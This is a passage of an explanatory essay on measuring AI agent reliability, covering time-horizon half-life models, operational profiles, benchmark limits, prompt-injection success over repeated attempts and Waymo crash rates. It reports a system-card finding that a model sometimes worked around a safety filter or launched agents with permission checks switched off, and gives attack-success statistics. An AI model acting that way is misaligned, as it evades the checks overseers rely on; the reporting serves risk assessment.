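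The formula (1 − e)^n holds only if every error is final. If the agent can repair some of its errors, the chance of success becomes (1 − e × u)^n, where e is the probability of an error at each step and u is the fraction of errors left unrepaired. With an error in 1% of steps and nine in ten of those repaired, the agent finishes 90% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. Teaching the agent to check its work has the same effect here as making it ten times more accurate, and it may be easier.

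The number of steps also depends partly on how the assessor divides the task. An assessor could describe the first task in the table as 100 steps with 99% success each, or as ten stages with 90.4% success each. Both give a 37% chance of success for the whole task. As with Vance's decisions, people can observe the overall figure, but the figure per step depends on the division they choose. A measure of length that does not depend on that choice would be convenient.

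### Ord's half-life

The research organisation METR measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs to do it. It pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and fits a curve that relates an agent's success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance that the agent will succeed. The 80% horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is 80%.

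Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a very simple model could explain METR's first results. For each minute of work that a person would need, the agent has the same chance of failing, however much of the task it has already done. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = exp(−λt)

where λ is the failure rate per minute of human working time. This is the formula for radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon, T50, is the half-life. In this model it does not matter whether someone describes an hour's work as sixty steps or six, because only the total time affects the result.

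Setting S(t) equal to a required success rate q and solving for t gives the longest task that the agent completes at that rate:

T_q = T50 × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

For q = 80%, the multiplier is 0.32, so the 80% length is about a third of the 50% length. The 90% length is about 1/7 of the 50% length, the 99% length about 1/70, and the 99.9% length about 1/700. An agent that completes half of the tasks that take a person an hour would complete 99% of tasks only if they took a person 52 seconds or less.

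The model also implies a mean time between failures. At the half-life, exp(−λ × T50) = 0.5, so λ = ln(2)/T50, and

MTBF = 1/λ = T50/0.693 = 1.44 × T50.

The agent with a one-hour horizon has a mean time between failures of about 87 minutes of human work. (Strictly, this is a mean time to failure, since an attempt ends when it fails.) METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If this agent works four times as fast as a person, it runs for about 22 minutes of clock time per failure.

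Ord noted that, under the model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work cannot simply do it twice. He also used the model to estimate how long users must wait for high reliability. Going from 50% to 99% success at a fixed task length takes about six doublings of the 50% horizon, which was doubling every seven months when he wrote, so he expected a delay of about four years.

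He also took the fit as indirect evidence about the cause of failure. Success should decline this way if long tasks are chains of subtasks and failing any one subtask fails the whole task. That would mean the agents of early 2025 were poor at recovering from their mistakes, so their u in the formula for recoverable errors would be close to one.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Ord offered the constant failure rate as a rough approximation. It fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. A constant rate predicts 0.32, and Ord judged the difference to be within the margin of error.

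Across models, though, agents consistently fail short tasks more often than Ord's constant-rate model predicts. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026, when he accepted a reanalysis of METR's data in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The reanalysis used a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k determines how the hazard rate changes during a task. The hazard rate is the failure rate at a given moment for an agent that has not failed so far. It is constant if k is 1, rises if k is greater and falls if k is smaller. Every model in the reanalysis had a k below 1, and the values clustered around 0.6. People had a k of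 about 0.37, so their success declines more slowly than the models' on very long tasks.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* models success without a hazard rate. It treats a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, much as a chess rating measures the strength of an opponent. Agents fail more often on long tasks in this model because those tasks are harder, not because they offer more chances to fail. In the simplest version, an agent's chance of success on a task of length t is T50/(T50 + t), where T50 is the length at which it succeeds half the time.

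For an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon, the three accounts have these consequences:

| Account | 80% length | 99% length | MTBF, in human working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 87 minutes |
| Weibull curve with k = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| Length as difficulty | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | no finite value |

METR found a four- to sixfold gap, which puts the 80% length at 10 to 15 minutes and fits the second and third accounts better than the first. The 99% lengths differ by a factor of 17. The Weibull agent also has nearly twice the MTBF of the constant-rate agent but is much worse at short tasks, because a few very long successes pull up its average. Comparing MTBFs would therefore mislead a buyer who wants an assistant for quick jobs. On the third account, the MTBF does not exist.

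The available data don't show which of these curves is more accurate at high success rates. Ord reports that the two fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does. He calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and METR declines to publish them. To estimate them, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the estimates.

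These curves may also appear to show a falling hazard because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a 10% chance of failure per minute, and half are easy, with a 1% chance. The average failure rate at the start is 5.5% per minute. After 30 minutes, the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks, and the average for the remaining tasks is about 1.5% per minute. The average has fallen by more than two-thirds, even though the rate within each task stayed constant. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

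METR's own results suggest that such differences are large. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For an operator who runs the same kind of task every day, a 50% success rate may therefore mean that the agent succeeds almost always or almost never. Running the task several times would show which, and this is one reason Rabanser and colleagues measure whether agents repeat their results.

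Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's type of curve is compatible with a failure rate that is constant within every task, and also with one that rises. METR's four- to sixfold gaps meet that condition, so the data behind Ord's change of mind do not establish that agents become safer as a task goes on.

Repeated runs of a task help show whether an agent's failure rate changes as it works. If the rate is constant, an agent has the same chance of succeeding twice at a one-hour task as of succeeding once at an equally demanding two-hour task. If the rate falls during a task, the agent is more likely to succeed at the single two-hour task. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's records of individual runs and found no evidence of a falling rate in any of the main analyses. For the five strongest models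 in METR's older data set, the results suggested a rising rate.

That conclusion assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. The 48-step problems began with the same steps as the 24-step problems. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Three further experiments gave the same result. In one, the success rate of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on the first 48 steps was about 32 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps.

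Most of the effect in Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In gpt-oss-20b the lists accounted for about half. The probability p in (1 − p)^n can therefore rise with n, so a developer who measures p on short tasks and extrapolates will underestimate the risk of failure on long ones. Both models are small by current standards and arithmetic chains are not agent work, so the size of the effect may be quite different for a leading agent.

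When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its failure rate returned to about that of a short task. Splitting a long job into parts could help agents in the same way, provided that someone or something verifies the result at each break, since the next part may otherwise start from a wrong result.

The time a task takes humans may be a poor scale for AI failures. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between two and 30 minutes of human time, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A constant failure rate per human minute would not produce this plateau.

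The evidence supports Ord's model as a rough guide near the 50% horizon, but not for identifying tasks that an agent will complete 99 times in 100. Anyone who needs that level of reliability has to measure it on the tasks in question.

### METR's latest horizons

The horizons have grown quickly since Ord's first paper. In early 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because the model had solved most of METR's tasks. By May METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November 2026 it published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to *AI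 Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, Ord's six doublings from 50% to 99% would take less than two years.

If the 50% horizon is 40 hours, the constant-rate model gives an MTBF of 58 hours of human work and a 99% length of 35 minutes. The Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives a 99% length of about two minutes. An agent described as able to do a week's work may therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person minutes.

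Apart from the choice of curve, the horizon is uncertain because it is calculated from human task times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines those times. METR averages the times of people who succeeded and uses estimates where nobody did. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raises them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changes by less than 10%, so the trend is much more certain than any single horizon.

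Real work can also be harder than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and mostly have a result that a program can check. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and score much lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal use. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Differences in the tasks and in how the companies judge success could explain part of the gap, but a company using an agent on its own projects should expect a shorter horizon than the benchmark's.

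A horizon describes the difficulty of a task, and METR warns that it is not the length of time an agent can act on its own. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes, and it may work through easy tasks for days. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. An agent could therefore work on such problems unattended for weeks without its horizon increasing, and it could get many of them wrong.

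The 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent fails half the time, so it is not a period of safe operation. METR's scoring also does not separate a failure that leaves a program unfinished from one that deletes the company's files. If an agent with a 40-hour horizon works five times as fast as a person, a task that takes a person a 40-hour week takes the agent eight hours, or about one night. If the constant-rate model holds, the manager will find a failed task on half of all mornings. To judge whether it is safe to leave the agent alone overnight, the manager needs to know how many of those failures do harm before anyone arrives to correct them.

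## How conditions of use change every failure figure

The number of overnight failures that do harm also depends on which tasks the manager hands over. An agent that has spent a month tidying spreadsheets may have an excellent record, but that record is poor evidence about how well it would pay invoices. A change in the operational profile, the mix of requests in real use, changes the failure probability. If kind k makes up a share w_k of all requests, and the system fails on a fraction p_k of them, the overall failure probability is

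p = w_1 × p_1 + w_2 × p_2 + … + w_K × p_K.

The shares add up to one, so p is a weighted average of the p_k. The developer can lower the p_k, but the shares depend on the users, so two customers can run identical software and correctly report different failure rates.

### One agent at three companies

Suppose an agent handles requests about a company's suppliers. Most are questions about whether the company has paid an invoice, and the agent gets one in 10,000 of these wrong. A few are instructions to change the bank account on file for a supplier, and it gets one in 50 of these wrong.

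| Company | Share of requests that change bank details | Failure probability per request | Failures in 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 1 in 5,000 | 20 |
| B | 5% | 1 in 900 | 110 |
| C | 20% | 1 in 245 | 408 |

Company C has 20 times as many failures as company A with the same agent. The mix of tasks also determines which improvement prevents more failures. If the developer makes invoice questions ten times more reliable, A's failures fall from 20 to 11 and C's from 408 to 401. Halving the error rate on bank details instead would reduce A's failures to 15 and C's to 208.

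A company's mix of requests can also change. Suppose A is pleased with the agent and lets it handle more changes of bank details, raising their share from 0.5% to 5% of requests. Over the same period, the developer releases a version that is half as likely to fail on either kind of request. A's failures still rise from 20 to 55 per 100,000 requests. This could easily happen, because people tend to give harder work to a system they have come to trust.

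The usual way to estimate the shares is to count requests in a log. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, give a range that allows for a short log. If m of M logged requests are of a given kind, the estimated share lies between

m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s).

The assessor chooses s, the number of imaginary extra requests added to the log. The lower limit is the share if none of them are of the kind in question, and the upper limit is the share if all of them are. If s is 2, a log of 200 requests that includes one change of bank details gives a share of 0.5% to 1.5%. For the agent above, the failure probability is then between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,500. A log of 20,000 requests with 100 changes narrows the share to between 0.50% and 0.51%.

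A longer log does not help predict failures on requests that nobody has made yet. Zhao adds that logs often have few examples of important groups of tasks, and that privacy rules limit what a company can record. Developers of driverless cars have the same problem with unusual road situations, which are rare in any log and may be the most dangerous.

### GPT-4o on two reading tests

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, applied the same reasoning to real test scores. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice reading questions from high-school exams. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. The researchers then assumed three different mixes of the two kinds of question. Weighting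 the raw scores by each mix gives these failure probabilities:

| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 11% |
| 51.7% | 28% | 13% |
| 90% | 41% | 15% |

A buyer whose questions resemble BoolQ would find the two models about equally reliable, while one whose questions resemble RACE-H would see nearly three times as many failures with GPT-4o as with the other model. Zhao uses this case to show that reliability depends on the user, but notes that the question mixes were illustrative and did not come from records of real use.

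The 55.2% is a little doubtful and may reflect a scoring problem. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, scored 82.0% on the same test, and one passage of the paper ranks GPT-4o second among the four models on RACE-H, which contradicts the table of scores. Both models are now old, and the mix would have the same effect on any model with such uneven scores.

Failure rates can also vary within one kind of request. Zhao reports that changing a prompt's format but not its meaning shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, by up to 76 percentage points. An assessor who tests only one phrasing of each question may therefore get a misleading p_k. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) proposes testing each question in several wordings and recording the share that succeed. It calls a question "reliable" for a model if every wording succeeds, "brittle" if only some do, and "absent" if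 none do.

Two models can both score 80% but fail in different ways. The first answers four-fifths of the questions correctly however the user words them, and always fails on the rest. The second answers every question correctly in four wordings out of five. If five colleagues ask the same question in their own words, the chance that all five get the right answer is 80% with the first model and 33% with the second. The chance that at least one of them does is still 80% with the first model, but almost 100% with the second. The first model is therefore better for a help desk that must treat everyone alike, and the second for a programmer who can rephrase a request until the code passes its tests.

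### Why a benchmark score is not a failure rate

People who build benchmarks usually want to compare models, so they look for tasks that some models pass and others fail. They have little reason to include thousands of easy requests, even if those make up most of real use. The mix of tasks in a benchmark therefore reflects the designers' choices. In the GPT-4o example, the 51.7% share is just the relative size of the two data sets.

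A benchmark will overstate failures in use if its tasks are harder than the users' tasks. It will understate them if its questions are cleaner than the users' questions, or if each test starts in a fresh session while users carry on long conversations.

Zhao explains the difference through two purposes of testing. Debug testing is meant to find faults for developers to fix, so testers deliberately choose difficult or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing estimates how often the system will fail in its intended use, so its cases have to represent that use. Zhao compares debug testing to a driving lesson, where the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres a learner finds hard, and acceptance testing to the driving test.

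For the supplier agent, a debug tester might write 1,000 confusing requests to change bank details and find that 60 fail. Those 60 failures help the developer find what to fix, but 6% is not the failure rate at any of the three companies. An acceptance tester might draw 1,000 requests at random from company A's log. If the agent fails on 1 in 5,000 of company A's requests, there is an 82% chance that none of the 1,000 would fail. The developer would then learn nothing about what to fix and would have only weak evidence that the failure rate is that low.

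The number of faults found is a poor guide to reliability because some faults cause failures far more often than others. A debug tester might find 100 of the IBM faults that each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years, but fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many failures as fixing all 100. According to the IBM study, most of the benefit of preventive repairs came from fixing a small number of frequent defects, which tended to appear early in a program's life.

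One set of tests can serve both purposes if the assessor corrects for the mix of requests. Suppose a tester tries 500 invoice questions, with no failures, and 500 changes of bank details, with ten failures. The raw failure rate is 1%. Weighting each kind of request by its share at company A gives a rate of 0.5% × 2%, or 1 in 10,000, and using company C's shares gives 1 in 250. The estimate for A is too low, because 500 invoice questions are too few to reveal an error rate of 1 in 10,000. The tested requests of each kind must also resemble the real ones, so the 60 failures on deliberately confusing requests could not be included. Zhao points out that weighting cannot make up for kinds of request that the tester left out.

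Figures from real use avoid some of these problems, but they still depend on who the users are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which covers the testing of two versions of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 did such things as work around a safety filter or start other agents with permission checks switched off in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs from the company's internal use. Anthropic's staff probably ask for more programming and research than most customers do, so the rate elsewhere could be higher or lower. The figure also includes only what the monitoring caught.

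### Do the classical measures apply to agents?

The formula for p needs a list of situations and their shares, and Rabanser and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet supply one for a general-purpose agent. They propose twelve measures in four groups instead:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is how much of its accuracy remains when a tool fails, the format of the data changes or the user rewords the request.
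- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how rarely the agent breaks rules, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

To measure consistency of results, the researchers run each task several times, calculate (2s − 1)^2, where s is the share of runs that succeed, and average over tasks. A task that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, four out of five scores 0.36, and three out of five scores 0.04. A task that fails every time also scores 1, so an agent that fails every task gets a perfect consistency score. The researchers want to separate consistency from ability because failures that always occur on the same tasks are easier to manage. If an agent always fails the same tenth of its tasks, a company can identify those tasks and give them to staff.

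Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customers who want to change bookings or get refunds. Each model tried every task five times. The researchers also reworded each task five ways, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. A language model judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

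Accuracy rose a lot over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, yet many did worse when the request was reworded. Their confidence matched their accuracy noticeably better than before. On GAIA, however, the models got no better at predicting which tasks they would fail, and some of the newest were worse. Agents broke fewer rules than before, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

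The study also shows how much a reliability figure depends on correct marking. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but the researchers excluded 24 that contained errors, such as wrong answer keys. On the full set, models looked more overconfident than they were, because some of their correct and confident answers counted as failures.

These measures can reveal weaknesses that a single accuracy figure would hide, but they do not predict how many failures a company will have next week. If rewording lowers one agent's accuracy from 100% to 90% and another's from 50% to 45%, both get a robustness score of 0.9, though the second fails far more often. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the two benchmarks they used cover few of the tasks agents do, that other software around the same models could give different results, and that the language-model judge may be unreliable.

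Zhao does not discuss their study but in effect answers it by proposing a narrower claim when the profile is open-ended, such as the acceptance rule for billing disputes. In that example, a conversation starts with a new dispute and ends when the customer gets an answer, is transferred to staff or gives up, or when the conversation reaches a length limit. A serious failure could be giving materially wrong advice, disclosing private account details, or telling a customer that an unresolved dispute is settled. The version assessed includes the model, its instructions, the documents it can search and its permissions, and a change to any of these can require a new assessment.

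The rule then depends on the upper confidence bound, the highest failure probability consistent with the test results at 95% confidence. In Zhao's illustration, an estimated 1.8% of conversations end in a serious failure, with an upper bound of 2.9%. That bound exceeds the 2.5% limit, so the company should not accept the service yet, even though the best estimate is below the limit. More testing might bring the bound below the limit, or it might show that the service is too unreliable.

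Both sides qualify their positions. Rabanser and colleagues do not reject the classical concepts. They expect the field to define failures, operating conditions and exposure for agents eventually, and they offer their measures as a first step. Zhao concedes that the proposed framework is a research plan that nobody has validated as a whole, and that it covers only language-model services, not full agents. An agent's earlier actions change the conditions for its later ones, and its tools can change while the model stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, who include Zhao, likewise limit their method to models that start each task in a fresh session.

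Tunctürk and colleagues have tried the classical approach on part of an agent system. The system takes a chemical, finds its page on the European Chemicals Agency's website and returns the official hazard statements listed there. They tested the last step, in which a model reads the page, by having three models each read the saved pages of nine chemicals ten times. They assumed a profile of 20% chemicals with one hazard statement and 80% with several.

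| Model | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Failure probability at 20/80 | Failure probability at 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 34% | 9% |

The last two columns are simple weighted averages, and the 80/20 mix is added here for comparison. The researchers' method also allows for uncertainty, so it gives GPT-5-mini a failure probability of up to 3.6% even though it had no recorded failures.

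The experiment shows that a failure probability for an agent's step can be calculated once someone fixes the task, the right answer and the mix. But all seven of Gemini's failures came from one chemical, so the 8% depends heavily on how typical that chemical is. When the researchers counted chemicals instead of runs, the range for GPT-5-mini widened to 0.4% to 34%. The experiment also used saved pages, which don't change the way the live web does. Rabanser and colleagues worry about those changes, so the result may not carry over to an agent that browses freely.

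### When someone chooses the situation

An operational profile depends on situations arriving in stable proportions, but an attacker can choose which situations arise. At company A, changes of bank details make up only 0.5% of requests, but a fraudster can send nothing else. The failure probability of 1 in 5,000 then no longer applies. Each of the fraudster's requests has at least a 1 in 50 chance of causing a failure, and carefully chosen wording can raise that chance. Zhao accepts that the risk from attackers who adapt to defences may not follow the profile, and calls for a separate security argument.

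An attacker can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability a, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − a)^n.

If each attack attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after 459. An agent that resists 99% of attempts may therefore offer little protection against someone who can make hundreds. Reports that give a success rate per attempt should also give the number of attempts.

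Some developers now publish both. Their tests concern prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives rates for one attempt and for 15, including for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The formula predicts more successes than the tests found:

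| Model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

This is probably because some situations are easy to attack, so the first few attempts succeed, while in others every attempt fails. Anthropic's tests of agents that operate a computer through its screen are an extreme case. In the tests where Opus 5 could reason before acting and had no added safeguards, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. The success rate was therefore about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, so the 0.54% average doesn't match the rate in any of them.

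The rate per attempt and the number of vulnerable scenarios can move in opposite directions. In coding tests on Claude Mythos 5, an added safeguard cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Both changes are small enough to be chance. Still, the number of scenarios matters more to a company that loses everything at the first breach, while the share of attempts matters more to one that suffers a small loss each time.

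The same model can fail at very different rates in different settings. According to VentureBeat, attackers failed in all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

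Newer models do much better on such tests, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model yet on the benchmark that produced the 15-attempt figures. But these rates also depend on the attackers. Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist all of them and still fail against a new one. In Anthropic's coding tests, the automated attacker had practised on earlier models, so one that had practised on Opus 5 might have succeeded more often.

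Other features of the tests probably exaggerate the danger. Anthropic let its attackers practise on the test scenarios and try many times, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target and risks detection with each attempt. An operator can reduce the number of attempts, n, by blocking a sender after a few suspicious messages. If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, a limit of five keeps the attacker's overall chance below 5%. The limit doesn't stop an attacker who tries once on each of 10,000 agents run by different operators, because each operator sees only one attempt. At a 0.2% success rate, about 20 of those attempts would succeed on average.

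## Driverless cars: what crash rates per mile show and miss

Few AI systems have a public record long enough to test whether a single failure rate can support a deployment decision. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, comes closest. Federal rules require it to report crashes, and it voluntarily publishes the miles its cars drive, so outsiders can check both figures used to calculate its crash rate.

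Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, miles between crashes | Human drivers, miles between crashes |
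|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1.5 million | 265,000 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 3.4 million | 620,000 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 90 million | 4.7 million |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. Such a small count may be partly due to luck, but even nine crashes would have been 84% fewer than expected. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for one to be statistically meaningful.

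Miles between crashes is the driving equivalent of MTBF, and it can make improvements hard to compare. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles between crashes halves the crash rate. Going from 750,000 to a million also adds 250,000 miles, but it cuts the rate by only a quarter. Waymo therefore follows a research checklist that recommends reporting crashes per mile.

### How Waymo makes the comparison

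Waymo counts every crash with the outcome being measured, whoever was at fault. To get the rate for human drivers, it divides police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates by the miles people drove there, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense areas.

People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo also raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower, instead of 82% lower.

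A robotaxi company counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so the fair comparison is with the number of human-driven vehicles that crash per mile. In 2022 American drivers had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the crash rate instead of the crashed-vehicle rate would make robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

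The percentage reduction also depends heavily on the human crash rate in each city. Waymo has 90% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in San Francisco, but only 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Its own rates are fairly close, at 0.67 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49. If Waymo expanded mainly into places with safer human drivers, its overall percentage reduction would fall even if its cars drove exactly as before.

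The count ignores fault, so it measures harm around the car more than the car's own errors. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 predicted from the human rate. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169, and these make up almost half of its injury crashes. Many were probably other drivers running into a Waymo, since *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

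### The insurers' study

Teoh and his colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, studied the period from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a total of 64 crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or one crash every 780,000 miles compared with one every 246,000. For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as in Waymo's own analysis.

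The researchers had to decide which crashes to count. Robotaxi companies had to report incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while around half of human crashes go unreported. After removing duplicates and events that were not crashes, the researchers had 736 reports from all companies. They read the descriptions and counted only the 22% in which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. The researchers always counted a crash if an airbag went off, but coded it as unlikely to reach the police if someone complained of pain but left the scene.

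Someone else might have counted the crashes differently. Small errors of judgement could change the 68% figure, but they could not erase Waymo's lower crash rate. Waymo would have needed about 203 such crashes to match the human rate, so the researchers would have had to miss more than two out of three.

The results for single cities are less certain. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin. Waymo had only begun limited operation in Austin in 2024, and IIHS describes the sample there as relatively small. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles there and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The early Austin result was therefore most likely due to chance, though the later figure covers a narrower class of crash and comes from Waymo itself.

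The San Francisco results are more puzzling. Waymo's own analysis shows a larger injury reduction there than in the other two older markets, but IIHS found its smallest reduction in all crashes there. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting to police may be the reason. If San Franciscans report a smaller share of their minor crashes than people elsewhere do, the human crash rate there looks lower than it is.

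IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Cruise, Zoox or any other company, because none had published its driverless miles. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, so the public can't calculate a crash rate per mile for most of the industry. Teoh and colleagues also call their method of reading each crash report unsustainable as fleets grow.

### Objections to the averages

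Critics of both studies, like ArthurB in his reply to Vance, consider the average human driver too easy a standard. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo does use an attentive driver as the standard in some of its other safety tests. A related objection is that Waymo's cars are new, while people's cars are often old. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared injury claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

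Waymo's cars also travel empty between passengers, which must lower the injury rate somewhat because nobody is inside to be hurt. But airbags in the Waymo deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and those deployments were 95% less frequent than in human-driven cars.

Night driving is harder to allow for because the data on human mileage are yearly averages, so Waymo cannot match the time of day. TechSpot reports that a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human crashes happened in the dark. This could mean that the cars drive worse at night or that they do more of their driving at night than humans do.

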